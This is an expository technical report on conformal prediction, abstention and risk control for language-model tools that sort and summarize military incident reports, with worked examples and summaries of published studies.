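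APS sets can also grow long, because the model's small probabilities for unlikely answers are often unreliable. Regularized adaptive prediction sets, or RAPS, add a penalty for answers far down the list. Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, a review of 106 studies, write the score as

$$s_{\text{RAPS}}(x, y) = \rho(y) + u\,p(y) + \lambda \max\big(0,\; r(y) - k_{\text{reg}}\big)$$

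Here ρ(*y*) is the total probability of the answers ranked above *y*, *r*(*y*) is the rank of *y*, and the penalty λ applies to each place below rank $k_{\text{reg}}$. With λ = 0.05 and $k_{\text{reg}}$ = 2, the fifth event type in the garbled report gets a penalty of 0.15. The team also computes the threshold from penalized scores, so the guarantee still holds. Setting λ to zero reduces the method to APS with the random fraction.

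With six event types, the list is too short for the penalty to matter much. The choice between LAC and APS matters more, and the multiple-choice tests below give some idea of the trade-off.

### Set sizes and coverage on multiple-choice questions

Here too, the public evidence comes mostly from exam-style questions. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first tests in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*. They tested LLaMA-13B, an open model that is weak by current standards, on 16 exam subjects with four options per question. They averaged the model's probabilities over ten prompts, used LAC with a 90% target, and repeated the experiment on 100 random splits of each subject into calibration and test questions.

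Coverage reached the 90% target in every subject, but the average set contained between 2.4 (marketing) and 3.7 (formal logic) of the four options. Picking options at random, without using the question, would take an average of 3.6 options to reach the same coverage. The sets therefore carried practically no information in formal logic, college chemistry and machine learning, because the model could not answer those questions reliably. Lowering the target to 80% reduced the average to 1.6 options in marketing but only to 3.2 in formal logic.

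Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, ran a much larger test of nine families of open models on five tasks, including reading comprehension and choosing the best summary of a document. Each task had 10,000 questions, half of them used for calibration. Each question had six options, two of which, "I don't know" and "None of the above", were never correct. For the models with 6 to 14 billion parameters, coverage averaged over both scores and three prompts was at least 89.5% on every task.

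Set sizes depended heavily on the model and the score. Qwen-14B, the most accurate of these mid-sized models, averaged 1.64 options with LAC and 2.70 with APS. The gap was widest on a commonsense task of choosing what happens next in a described event, where the model's top answer was right 91.0% of the time. LAC returned almost exactly one option per question and covered 91.4%. APS returned 3.03 options and covered 99.2%, so it added about two options per question for coverage beyond the requested level. Part of the excess may come from the researchers filling empty sets with the top option.

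More accurate models usually had smaller sets, but not always. On a task of choosing the next line in a dialogue, InternLM-7B was right 44% of the time and MPT-7B only 24%, yet their sets were about the same size (3.63 and 3.59 options). A team comparing models for a sorting tool should therefore check set size on its own reports as well as accuracy.

In the same study, the researchers also tested commercial models. Option probabilities were unavailable for these models, so they used agreement among 50 replies to each question instead. On general exam questions, GPT-4 reached 90.4% coverage with an average of 1.65 options per set, compared with 3.05 for GPT-3.5. To check the substitute, they ran Qwen-72B both ways and got sets of similar size, averaging 2.43 options from sampled replies and 2.33 from the model's own probabilities. Fifty calls per query would be expensive for a tool that handles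 1,000 queries a day, but the result matters to buyers of closed models because the method doesn't require option probabilities.

The review by Ashby and colleagues is even more favorable to methods that work without a model's raw scores. Across the studies they compared, these methods came closer to the target coverage on average and had smaller sets than methods that use the scores. Ashby and colleagues had expected them to do worse, since a model's scores contain more information than its replies. The advantage was larger for free text than for listed answers. These results weaken the assumption that a team needs raw scores, but they don't prove that nothing is lost without them, because the studies used different models, tasks and error rates.

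More recent tests found similar coverage. *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (2025) applied the method to models that answer questions about images. Coverage was at or above 90% for most models and datasets, with small dips on the harder datasets, and LAC again gave smaller sets. *URAG* (2026), a benchmark for models that look up documents before answering, reports that APS sets grow especially when the retrieved text leaves the model's probabilities spread out. This is a realistic concern for a tool that searches a large archive of policy documents.

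In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models with LAC. On a hard exam benchmark, average coverage was 90.2% when the settings were the same for calibration and use, and 63.9% when they differed. Coverage had also fallen below the guaranteed level in the earlier 2023 exam tests when the researchers calibrated on one subject and tested on another, in one case to about 83%.

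### An average over all queries

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee covers queries as a whole and not each kind of query. Suppose that 95% of the headquarters reports are routine and 5% are of a rare kind, such as drones that crash into equipment. The model confidently labels most of these crashes "equipment failure", while the correct label is "drone sighting". If the sets contain the right answer for 94% of routine reports and 14% of rare ones, total coverage is

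$$0.95 \times 0.94 + 0.05 \times 0.14 = 0.893 + 0.007 = 0.90$$

The tool's prediction sets include the correct answer for 900 of 1,000 reports, which exactly meets its 90% target. But the sets miss the correct answer on 43 of the 50 rare reports, compared with 57 of the 950 routine ones, and the rare reports may be the ones that a commander cares about most.

A larger calibration set wouldn't help, because the threshold would still be a single number that suits the routine reports. Switching to APS might help if the model spreads its probability over several answers on the rare reports. But in this example the model assigns high probability to a wrong answer, and no score computed from its probabilities can distinguish such a report from an easy one.

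Ideally, the 90% guarantee would hold for every possible query, which statisticians call conditional coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates note that no method can achieve this in general without further assumptions, and they recommend two checks instead. The first is to measure coverage separately for each group of queries, as with calibration, and report the lowest result. The second is to do the same for each set size, which does not require choosing groups. If sets with one member contain the truth much less often than sets with three, users are most likely to be misled when the tool looks most certain.

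Both checks require many labels. Among 499 reports, only about 25 would be of the rare kind, enough to detect coverage of 14% but too few to distinguish 80% from 90%. Using a separate threshold for each group might correct the coverage, but the same shortage of labels makes those thresholds hard to set.

### When the set has one answer

The headquarters tool acted on sets with one member and sent longer ones to an analyst. Even with a 90% guarantee on the sets, more than 10% of the automatic answers can be wrong.

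Suppose a tool produces sets for 1,000 reports with exactly 90% coverage, so 100 sets leave out the correct answer. If 600 sets have one member and 80 of the misses are among them, the tool answers 600 reports by itself and gets 80 wrong, an error rate of 13%. The other 20 misses are among the 400 longer sets, a rate of 5%. Misses tend to be more common in small sets because a longer set rules out fewer answers, and a set with all six event types can't miss. The longer sets raise the average coverage, but the tool doesn't act on them.

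For tasks with only two possible answers, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, worked out the error rate of single-answer sets exactly. An empty set is always a miss, and a set with both answers never is. All other misses must therefore be in the single-answer sets:

$$\text{error rate of single-answer sets} = \frac{\alpha - P(\text{empty set})}{P(\text{single-answer set})}$$

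Suppose a tool marks reports as urgent or not urgent, with α = 0.10. If 60% of its sets have one answer, 2% are empty and 38% have both, the error rate among the one-answer sets is (0.10 − 0.02)/0.60, again about 13%. The team can estimate this rate without new labels by counting the sets of each size. The formula is exact only if the tool learns the right answer after every query and updates its calibration each time. With a fixed calibration set, the formula needs an allowance for an unlucky draw of calibration examples. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues say earlier papers left this allowance out.

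With six event types, sets of two to five answers can also leave out the correct answer, so the formula gives only an upper limit. In the example with 600 single-answer sets and none empty, the limit is 0.10/0.60, or 17%. If only 200 of the 1,000 sets had one answer, the limit would be 50%, which is too high to be useful. The guarantee for the automatic answers is therefore weakest when the tool is unsure about most reports.

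Experiments on language models show that the error rate of single-answer sets can vary widely under the same 90% coverage target. Ye and colleagues sorted InternLM-7B's results on general exam questions by set size. With LAC, the answers in single-answer sets were wrong 19.6% of the time, almost twice the nominal 10%. With APS, they were wrong 7.3% of the time, but the sets averaged about 3.75 options, compared with 3.23 for LAC, which leaves more work for people. Kumar and colleagues, however, found that LLaMA-13B's single-answer sets had close to 90% coverage in most subjects, even with LAC.

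Changing α is a clumsy way to control the error rate of automatic answers. A smaller α makes the sets longer, so fewer of them have one answer. A larger α shortens them, but past a certain point the single-answer sets start to become empty. On one dataset of chemical compounds, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues could get at most about 40% single-answer sets from a simple classifier, whatever error rate they chose. An empty set suggests that the report resembles none of the known types, while a long set means that several types fit. Reports with either kind of set should go to an analyst, and it would be useful to tell the analyst which kind it was.

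A different score can produce more single-answer sets at the same coverage. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes one that often cuts the share of sets without exactly one answer by a large fraction, such as 20%, while making the average set only slightly larger. For the headquarters tool, a 20% cut would mean 680 automatic answers instead of 600. But the coverage guarantee would still apply to all 1,000 reports together, not to the automatic answers alone. The error rate among automatic answers would fall from 13% to 12% if the 80 extra answers added no errors, but rise to 14% if they added 15.

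Some methods directly control the coverage of single-answer sets, which the paper that introduced LAC already distinguished from the coverage LAC controls. A team using ordinary conformal sets can still act on single answers, but it has to measure the error rate of those answers on labeled reports it did not use to set the threshold, and give that rate to whoever approves the tool.

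## Conformal methods for free-text answers

The headquarters tool can score each of six event types, but it can't score every possible summary of a report, because the same facts can be worded in too many ways to list. Instead, it can build a small set of sampled answers, adding more until the set probably contains an acceptable one. Or it can split a single answer into claims and delete the weakest. Ashby and colleagues class these as separate families, open-ended calibration and conformal factuality.

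### Sampling until one answer is acceptable

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) developed the sampling approach in *Conformal Language Modeling*. The tool repeatedly samples answers to the same question from the model. It discards any answer that the model gives too low a probability or that nearly repeats one already in the set. After each sample, the tool computes a confidence score for the whole set. It stops when the score reaches a threshold or when it has drawn a maximum number of samples (20 in the experiments).

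Suppose each answer to "what caused the damage?" had an independent 40% chance of being acceptable. Five samples would then include at least one acceptable answer with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. In practice, nobody knows the true probability, it differs between questions, and the samples aren't independent because a model can repeat the same mistake. The team therefore has to use labeled examples to choose the three thresholds (quality, similarity and stopping).

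It runs each combination of thresholds on the calibration questions and counts the sets that contain no acceptable answer. If the true failure rate were α, the chance of seeing so few failures would be

$$p = P\big(\text{Binomial}(n, \alpha) \le \text{failures}\big)$$

A combination passes if *p* is at most δ, for example 5%. With 499 calibration questions and α = 0.1, it can fail on at most 38 of them, or 7.6%. Some bad combinations would pass by luck if the team tried hundreds, so Quach and colleagues rank the combinations on one part of the data, test them in that order on the rest, and stop at the first that fails. Any combination that passes satisfies

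$$P\Big(P\big(\text{set contains an acceptable answer} \mid \text{calibration set}\big) \ge 1-\alpha\Big) \ge 1-\delta$$

With these numbers, the team can be 95% confident that at least 90% of future prediction sets will contain an acceptable answer. The basic conformal guarantee is for 90% only on average over calibration sets.

The tests covered chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions. Averaged over 100 trials, the failure rate never exceeded the target. On trivia, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities produced sets less than half as large, on average, as those from a rule that only counted samples. On the longer texts, the counting rule, which doesn't require probabilities, produced sets of about the same size as the other rules did.

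The guarantee is available only if the model can produce an acceptable answer often enough. If all 20 samples are unacceptable for 15% of reports, no thresholds can reach 90%, and the procedure correctly returns no valid setting. An analyst also has to read the whole set without knowing which answer is acceptable, which is easy for five short causes of damage but tedious for five summaries.

*TECP* (Xu, 2025) tested a simpler version on two question-answering datasets with six open models. Each model gave ten answers per question. The method scored each answer by its token entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability at each step, and kept the answers that scored below a conformal threshold. With a 90% target, coverage was between 94% and 100% for most models.

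These results are weaker than they look. For every model, the sets held about nine of the ten samples at a 90% target, eight at 80%, and so on down to one at 10%. Keeping the same share of samples at random would give the same sizes, so the sizes don't show that entropy picked out the wrong answers. Before calibrating and testing, Xu also removed every question for which no sample was correct. A tool in use can't do this, because it has no way to identify those questions. The paper presents the method as suitable for black-box models, but the method needs the model's token probabilities.

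### Deleting claims from a single answer

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, return one text instead of several. They treat the text as representing the set of all more detailed accounts that would make it true. Deleting a claim enlarges this set, just as a looser threshold adds event types to a prediction set. For example, "A generator was damaged by a fuel leak" fits only accounts with a fuel leak, but deleting "by a fuel leak" makes it also fit accounts with a bad cable or a lightning strike. An empty text fits every account, so it can't be wrong.

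In practice, a model splits the answer into separate claims, and each claim gets a score *s*, such as the share of additional sampled answers that support it. For each calibration answer *i*, annotators mark the claims true or false, and the team records the highest score of any false claim:

$$r_i = \max\{\, s(c) : c \text{ is a false claim in answer } i \,\}$$

If the answer has no false claims, $r_i$ is 0. The threshold $\hat{q}$ is the *k*-th smallest $r_i$, with *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as before. The tool keeps only claims that score above $\hat{q}$. After this filtering, a new answer has no false claims exactly when its own *r* is at or below $\hat{q}$. This happens with probability at least 1 − α, by the same ranking argument as for event types.

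Suppose the headquarters tool writes a five-claim summary of the generator report and scores each claim against ten more summaries. The team has 99 past summaries with every claim checked. The 80th, 90th and 95th smallest values of *r* across these summaries are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, which are the thresholds for targets of 80%, 90% and 95%.

| Claim | Score | True? | Kept at 80% | Kept at 90% | Kept at 95% |
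|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke came from a generator | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A power cable burned | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody was injured | 0.8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A fuel leak caused the fire | 0.6 | No | Yes | No | No |
| The crew switched to a backup generator | 0.4 | Yes | No | No | No |

A 90% target means that at least 90% of filtered summaries contain no false claims, which is much stricter than having 90% of claims true. At this target, the filter removes the false claim about the fuel leak, but also the true one about the backup generator, which scored lower. At 95%, it also removes the statement that nobody was injured. At 80%, the false claim stays in, and this summary is one of the up to 20% that can contain a false claim under the guarantee.

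A model then turns the remaining claims back into prose. The guarantee assumes that this step neither adds nor drops a claim. For example, "Smoke came from a generator after a power cable burned" adds an order of events that neither original claim contained. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the list of claims next to the text so that users can check the rewriting.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) explains that each claim also has to stand on its own, because the method compares it with the truth independently of the others. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's math examples, the filter removed a wrong intermediate step and left a correct but unfinished calculation. In an assessment, the filter could keep a conclusion after removing the evidence for it.

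### How much text is left

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 hand-labeled answers from each of three datasets. About a quarter of its short biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On search-engine questions and math problems, around 75% of answers were error-free before filtering. Filtering raised this by about 15 points and removed roughly a quarter of the claims from the search-engine answers and a tenth from the math answers. With so few labels, the share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about nine points across random splits.

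Later studies found that more claims had to be removed. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) applied the original scoring to GPT-3.5 answers to medical questions with a 90% target, and only 24% of claims were kept. The scores were too weakly related to whether claims were true, so removing the last few false claims meant removing many true ones. They then learned a weighted combination of four scores, chosen to keep as many claims as possible under the same guarantee, which raised the share to 39%.

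Their other remedy is to let the target vary by question. For "How often is a shingles vaccine required?", a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly the whole answer, but a 63% guarantee left almost all of it. The method picks the level that should keep at least 70% of claims and reports it to the user. The reported levels, mostly between 50% and 85%, matched the observed share of error-free answers well. An analyst would get a readable summary with a reliable estimate of the chance that it has no errors. But at 63%, more than a third of such summaries contain at least one false claim, and the analyst can't tell from the estimate which claim to check.

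A single threshold treats easy and hard subjects alike, just as it treats all event types alike. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict from a prompt's wording how strict the filter needs to be. Their method divides each claim's uncertainty by this prediction and applies one conformal threshold to the results. They trained the network on a separate part of the calibration data, so the overall guarantee holds even if the network's predictions are poor.

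The experiments tested three open models on eight subjects, such as books, cities and historical events, with 300 answers per subject and a target of 80% of filtered answers being error-free. With a single threshold, Mistral 7B's filtered answers were error-free 85.6% of the time for inventions but 73.3% for landmarks. The adaptive method brought these to 81.0% and 79.0%, and cut the average gap from the target across all eight subjects from 3.60 percentage points to 0.87. Separate thresholds for each subject cut the gap further, to 0.33, but they require knowing the subject of every prompt. The adaptive method is therefore attractive for a headquarters that can't sort its free-text questions neatly by subject.

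The adaptive method doesn't keep more text than the single threshold. Both removed over 80% of Mistral's claims, including about 82% of the correct ones, and answers kept fewer than four claims on average. These were small models writing from memory. A stronger model working from the report should lose less, although results for tools that look up documents are not encouraging so far.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied questions whose answers may require several rounds of document search. Across two models and three datasets, between 56% and 76% of unfiltered answers were fully supported. Filtering with a 95% target raised this to between 95.8% and 97.2%, but kept only 4% to 31% of claims and left between 49% and 90% of answers empty.

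An empty answer counts as a success under the guarantee, so only answers that still contain text can fail. In the worst case, 9.7% of answers contained text, and between 2.8% and 4.2% of all answers failed. Therefore, between 29% and 43% of the answers a user would see contained an unsupported claim, despite the 95% target. Single-answer prediction sets have a milder form of the same problem.

The calibration sets of 30 questions explain part of the loss. At 95%, the formula picks position ⌈31 × 0.95⌉ = 30, so the worst calibration answer sets the threshold. A few hundred labeled answers would probably allow a looser filter. Better scores would also help. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that small models trained to judge whether a passage supports a claim matched or beat large language models as scorers, with less than a hundredth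 of the computation.

Chen and colleagues also recommend reporting how many answers are not empty, how many of those are free of errors, and how often the remaining text still contains enough to answer the question. A buyer should ask for all three. Filtering can't add information, so if the last figure is low, it may be better to withhold the whole answer and send the query to an analyst.

### Extracting facts from reports

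Many defense tasks need less than a summary, such as pulling names, places, equipment and events out of reports and entering them in a database. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) studies a civilian version of this task. The tool accepts extracted items when the model's confidence is high enough and sends the rest to a person. The goal is to limit the false discovery rate, which is the share of accepted items that are wrong.

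Limiting the share of accepted items that are wrong is a weaker guarantee than an error-free summary. If 10% of accepted items are wrong and the errors are independent, a report with ten accepted items is entirely correct only 35% of the time. But the weaker guarantee suits a database, where users look up single facts, and it lets the tool keep correct items from a report that also contains an incorrect one.

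GPT-4.1 extracted about 110,000 scored items from 1,000 US drug labels, and 97.7% were correct, so a 5% error target required no filtering overall. But with a separate threshold for each section of the labels, the tool had to reject 42% of items on contraindications, 60% on drug interactions and everything on use in children.

Free-text chest X-ray reports were harder than the drug labels. With a 5% target, neither GPT-4.1 nor Llama 4 Maverick could accept any items. At 10%, Llama rejected 19.6% of items and GPT-4.1 rejected 59.3%. GPT-4.1 rejected more mainly because its confidence was a less reliable guide to which items were right. Both models were overconfident on these reports, whereas GPT-4.1 was underconfident on most sections of the drug labels. Military message traffic may resemble the X-ray reports more than the drug labels because it is also terse and irregular.

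Neither model met the target of at most 10% errors among accepted items on the test half of the X-ray data. Of the accepted items, 87.0% were correct for Llama and 87.6% for GPT-4.1. Shrestha and Kim describe the target as guaranteed, but their rule picks the lowest threshold that meets it on the calibration items, which leaves no margin for chance. A team could add a margin with a binomial test like the one Quach and colleagues use, applied to whole reports if errors within a report tend to occur together.

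Hedged statements caused the most trouble. The models sometimes recorded a finding as definitely present when the radiologist had written that it "cannot be excluded". At the 10% target, the filter rejected every item that either model labeled uncertain. Incident and intelligence reports often contain such wording, and a tool that turns "possible drone" into "drone" makes the kind of mistake that spreads once it is in a database.

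### Who decides what is correct

An event-type label is right or wrong, but someone has to decide whether a free-text claim counts as true. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that their guarantee covers only that decision. Their proof works for any judge, whether an expert, a crowd worker or an automated checker.

They labeled the answers themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. They counted subjective claims as correct, which makes little difference in a biography. But an assessment consists largely of judgments, such as "the unit is poorly prepared", and under this rule the filter could keep all of them without breaking its guarantee. A defense team would need its own rule for judgments, perhaps that the cited evidence supports them, and analysts who apply it consistently.

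Labeling 99 summaries with five claims each takes 495 human decisions, so most of the larger studies use a language model as the judge. In Rehman and Yeh's experiments, the same model wrote the answers, split them into claims and checked the claims, so it could easily have approved its own mistakes. If a judge misses a false claim in 5% of filtered summaries, a 90% guarantee based on its labels is really only an 85% guarantee.

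Quach and colleagues partly answer this objection. They prove that if the judge never accepts a bad answer, their guarantee also holds for what is truly acceptable, however many good answers the judge rejects. The same logic applies to claims, where an overly strict judge removes good claims but does not make the remaining text less reliable. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4o, with people on 40 claims and found that in most disagreements the judge was stricter. But 40 claims are too few to rule out the opposite error, accepting bad claims. A team that uses a model as judge should have analysts recheck a much larger sample of the claims the model approved, and subtract the error rate they find from the guarantee.

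In the document-search and extraction studies, a claim counts as correct if it matches the source, so even a perfect judge would miss errors in the source itself. If the generator report wrongly states that nobody was injured, a summary that repeats this counts as correct. So would a summary that repeats a prisoner's lie or a claim from a planted document. The analyst still has to judge the source, but this standard is reasonable for a summarizing tool, which is meant to reproduce its sources faithfully, as long as the label on the screen says "supported by the reports" and not "true".

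### Missing facts

The guarantees for claim deletion also don't cover omissions. Suppose the burned cable supplied power to a field hospital, and the summary didn't say so. If every claim in the summary were true, it would count as a success even though it left out what the commander most needed to know. Deletion makes this worse, because rare and surprising facts tend to appear in fewer of the sampled answers and so get low scores.

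*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) reverses the method to deal with this. It scores each sentence in a document for importance and builds the summary from the sentences that score above a threshold. People mark the important sentences in a set of calibration documents, and the method sets the threshold low enough that summaries keep all the important sentences, or a chosen share of them, at the target rate. It typically fails by producing summaries that are too long, because poor importance scores force it to keep nearly every sentence.

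The tool copies sentences straight from the document, so it can't invent details such as a fuel leak, though a sentence may still mislead out of context. This method may be the better choice for incident reports of a page or two. It doesn't help with an assessment that has to combine many reports and draw a conclusion. It also requires analysts to agree on what is important, which can be harder than agreeing on what is true.

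## Abstention and the tradeoff between coverage and risk

A tool that withholds its doubtful answers makes fewer mistakes but leaves more work for people. Suppose the headquarters tool would get 200 of its 1,000 daily queries wrong if it answered all of them. If it instead defers the 300 queries with the lowest confidence scores to analysts, it makes 35 errors in the other 700, and its error rate falls from 20% to 5%. Analysts then review 300 queries a day, including 135 that the tool would have answered correctly.

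### The risk-coverage curve

The rule that decides whether the tool answers is its selector. Most selectors compare the confidence score $s(x)$ with a threshold τ:

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (answer)} & \text{if } s(x) \ge \tau \\ 0 \text{ (abstain)} & \text{if } s(x) < \tau \end{cases}$$

The answer rate is the probability that the tool answers, and the selective risk is the error rate among the answers it gives:

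$$\text{answer rate} = P(g(x) = 1), \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{P(\text{wrong and } g(x) = 1)}{P(g(x) = 1)}$$

For the headquarters tool, these are 0.70 and 0.035/0.70 = 0.05.

How far the selective risk falls depends on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Deferring 300 queries at random would have left the error rate at 20%. If every wrong answer had scored below every right one, the tool could have removed all its errors by deferring only 200. Real scores fall somewhere in between, and each threshold gives a different pair of numbers:

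| Queries answered | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| 900 | 130 | 14% |
| 700 | 35 | 5% |
| 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 300 | 3 | 1% |

Plotting selective risk against answer rate gives the risk-coverage curve, where "coverage" means the answer rate. The area under the curve, or AURC, is the average selective risk over all answer rates, and lower is better. For *N* test answers sorted from most to least confident, it is

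$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\text{errors among the } i \text{ most confident answers}}{i}$$

If one of four answers is wrong and it has the lowest confidence, the four selective risks are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the AURC, their mean, is 0.06. If the wrong answer has the highest confidence, the risks are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.52. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that the AURC puts too much weight on the most confident errors. Its alternative divides the errors by all queries instead of only the answered ones, which gives 0.06 and 0.25 in the same two cases.

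A defense team may well want to penalize confident errors heavily. A more practical problem is that both area metrics average over answer rates the team would never use. If 1,000 queries arrive each day and analysts can review 300 of them, the team should compare tools at an answer rate of 70%.

### Chow's rule

One way to choose the threshold is to put a price on errors and reviews. Suppose an analyst's review costs 1 unit and a wrong answer costs 20. If *p* is the probability that the tool's answer is right, answering costs 20(1 − *p*) on average and deferring costs 1. The tool should therefore answer only when 20(1 − *p*) < 1, which means *p* > 0.95. In general, it should answer when

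$$p > 1 - \frac{\text{cost of a review}}{\text{cost of a wrong answer}}$$

This is Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. In this form it assumes that the analyst always gets the answer right.

At these prices, a 5% error rate is a bad choice for the headquarters tool. Answering 700 queries costs 300 for reviews and 35 × 20 = 700 for errors, a total of 1,000, which is the same as having analysts review every query. Answering 500 costs only 700, and answering 300 costs 760. The 5% is an average over all 700 answers, and the least certain ones are wrong more often. Going from 500 answers to 700 adds 25 errors in 200 answers, so each extra answer costs 2.5 on average, compared with 1 for a review.

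Chow's rule requires calibrated confidence. The headquarters tool needed a temperature of 2, which turns a raw score of 0.95 into 0.81. An answer with that raw score would have an expected loss of 20 × 0.19 = 3.8, almost four times the loss from a review. An answer would need a raw score of at least 0.997 to have a 95% chance of being right.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the confidence only has to be accurate enough to put each answer on the correct side of the threshold. A tool that reports 0.99 when the true figure is 0.97 still makes the right decision, unless the threshold lies between the two.

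A team can fix the share of queries a tool answers without calibrating its scores. If analysts can review 300 queries a day, the team sorts a typical day's queries by score and sets the threshold just above the 300th lowest. This requires no labels, only scores that rank the queries well. Temperature scaling of a single score never changes that ranking.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compared three goals: the lowest total cost, the highest answer rate under an error limit, and the lowest error rate at a required answer rate. They proved that the best strategy for each goal is to answer when the chance of an error is below some cutoff and abstain when it is above. A team can therefore use the same scores for any of the three goals and change only how it finds the cutoff.

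It is often hard to set numerical penalties for errors and abstentions. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of choosing the penalty for an autopilot handing control back to the driver. A commander would have similar trouble deciding how heavily to penalize a missed cyber intrusion. Teams can often agree more easily on a maximum error rate, but they then need labeled queries to show that the tool meets it.

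### How many labels a guarantee takes

As with the X-ray reports, choosing the lowest threshold that meets the error limit on the calibration set leaves no margin for sampling error. If the tool made 35 errors in 700 answers (5%) on the calibration set, its true error rate could easily be 6%.

A binomial bound adds the margin. Suppose the team fixes a threshold in advance, and the tool then answers *m* labeled queries and gets *k* wrong. The bound is the error rate *b* at which so few errors would have a probability of only δ:

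$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j} b^j (1-b)^{m-j} = \delta$$

With δ = 0.05, the team can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most *b*. For 35 errors in 700 answers, *b* is about 6.6%. To claim a true error rate of at most 5% with the same confidence, the team could accept at most 25 errors in 700 answers, an observed rate of 3.6%.

If the tool makes no errors, the formula reduces to $(1-b)^m = \delta$. Showing an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence then takes

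$$m = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.1$$

or 299 answered queries without a single error. One error raises the requirement to 473 and two errors raise it to 628. Only answered queries count, so at an answer rate of 70% the team would have to label about 430 queries to get 299 answers, and at 30% about 1,000.

A good tool can still fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of giving 299 correct answers in a row. A team that expects to promise an error rate of at most 1% should therefore plan to test many more than 299 answers.

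### Trying many thresholds

The binomial bound holds for one threshold chosen in advance. If the team computes it for many thresholds on the same queries and keeps the most convenient one, that threshold may have passed by luck. With ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing, the chance of at least one false pass would be about 40%. Tests at neighboring thresholds share most of their queries, so the actual chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

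The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. For ten thresholds, each test uses δ = 0.005, and the number of error-free answers required for a 1% limit rises from 299 to 528. For 100 thresholds, it rises to 757. The requirement grows slowly, but the increase is noticeable if a team wants to consider every possible score as a threshold.

Geifman and El-Yaniv keep the number of tests small with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of candidate thresholds. With 1,000 labeled examples, this takes only ten tests. They tried the method on a network that sorted small photographs into ten categories with about 93.5% accuracy. Using roughly 5,000 labeled images, they could guarantee with 99.9% confidence an error rate below 1% while the network answered on 79% of the test images. The measured error rate was 0.92%.

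These were photographs, and the network's scores ranked them well. When scores rank answers badly, the search can return a threshold whose risk bound is far above the limit. The bound is still valid, but the team has to check it against the limit before using the threshold.

A team can avoid the Bonferroni correction for a fixed list of thresholds by choosing one threshold on half of its labels and testing it on the other half. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes both methods. Splitting leaves fewer labels for the final test, so it makes most sense when the list would be long.

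The team can also test the thresholds in a fixed order, strictest first, and stop at the first failure, as Quach and colleagues did with sampled answers. *Learn then Test* (2021) shows that this needs no correction for multiple testing. But the strictest thresholds leave the fewest answers, so the procedure can stop immediately for lack of data. For a 1% limit, the team should start at a threshold that leaves several hundred answered queries. *COIN* (2025) applies binomial bounds of this kind to question answering by language models. It relies on the error rate rising as the tool answers more doubtful questions, which usually happens but is not certain.

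### Conformal abstention

The conformal approach to abstention needs a smaller margin, but controls a different quantity. Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction from missed answers to other kinds of loss. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, used it to decide when a language model should say "I don't know". They count a loss of 1 when the model answers and is wrong, and 0 when it is right or abstains. The method picks the lowest threshold at which

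$$\frac{\text{errors on the calibration set} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

With 999 calibration queries and α = 0.05, the tool may answer at most 49 of them incorrectly. If the queries are exchangeable, the chance that it answers a new query incorrectly is then at most 5%, averaged over possible calibration sets.

The 5% is a share of all queries, including those on which the tool abstains. At this target, the headquarters tool would answer about 730 queries and get 49 wrong, an error rate of 6.7% among the answers that users see. A tool that answered only 100 queries and got 49 wrong would also meet the target. Buyers should therefore ask whether a promised error rate refers to all queries or only to answered ones.

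In the experiments, Google's Gemini Pro answered each question and then wrote ten more answers. The confidence score was the number of those it judged to agree with the original. The method kept errors within the limit on both question sets, whereas choosing a threshold without a margin could exceed the limit when the calibration set was small. The agreement score led to fewer abstentions than a score based on the model's own probabilities on the set with longer answers, and the two did about equally well on short trivia answers.

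Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used an automated check to determine which answers were right. They estimated that the true error rate on the longer answers could be up to five percentage points higher than the measured one, which is as large as the entire error limit for a tool with a 5% limit.

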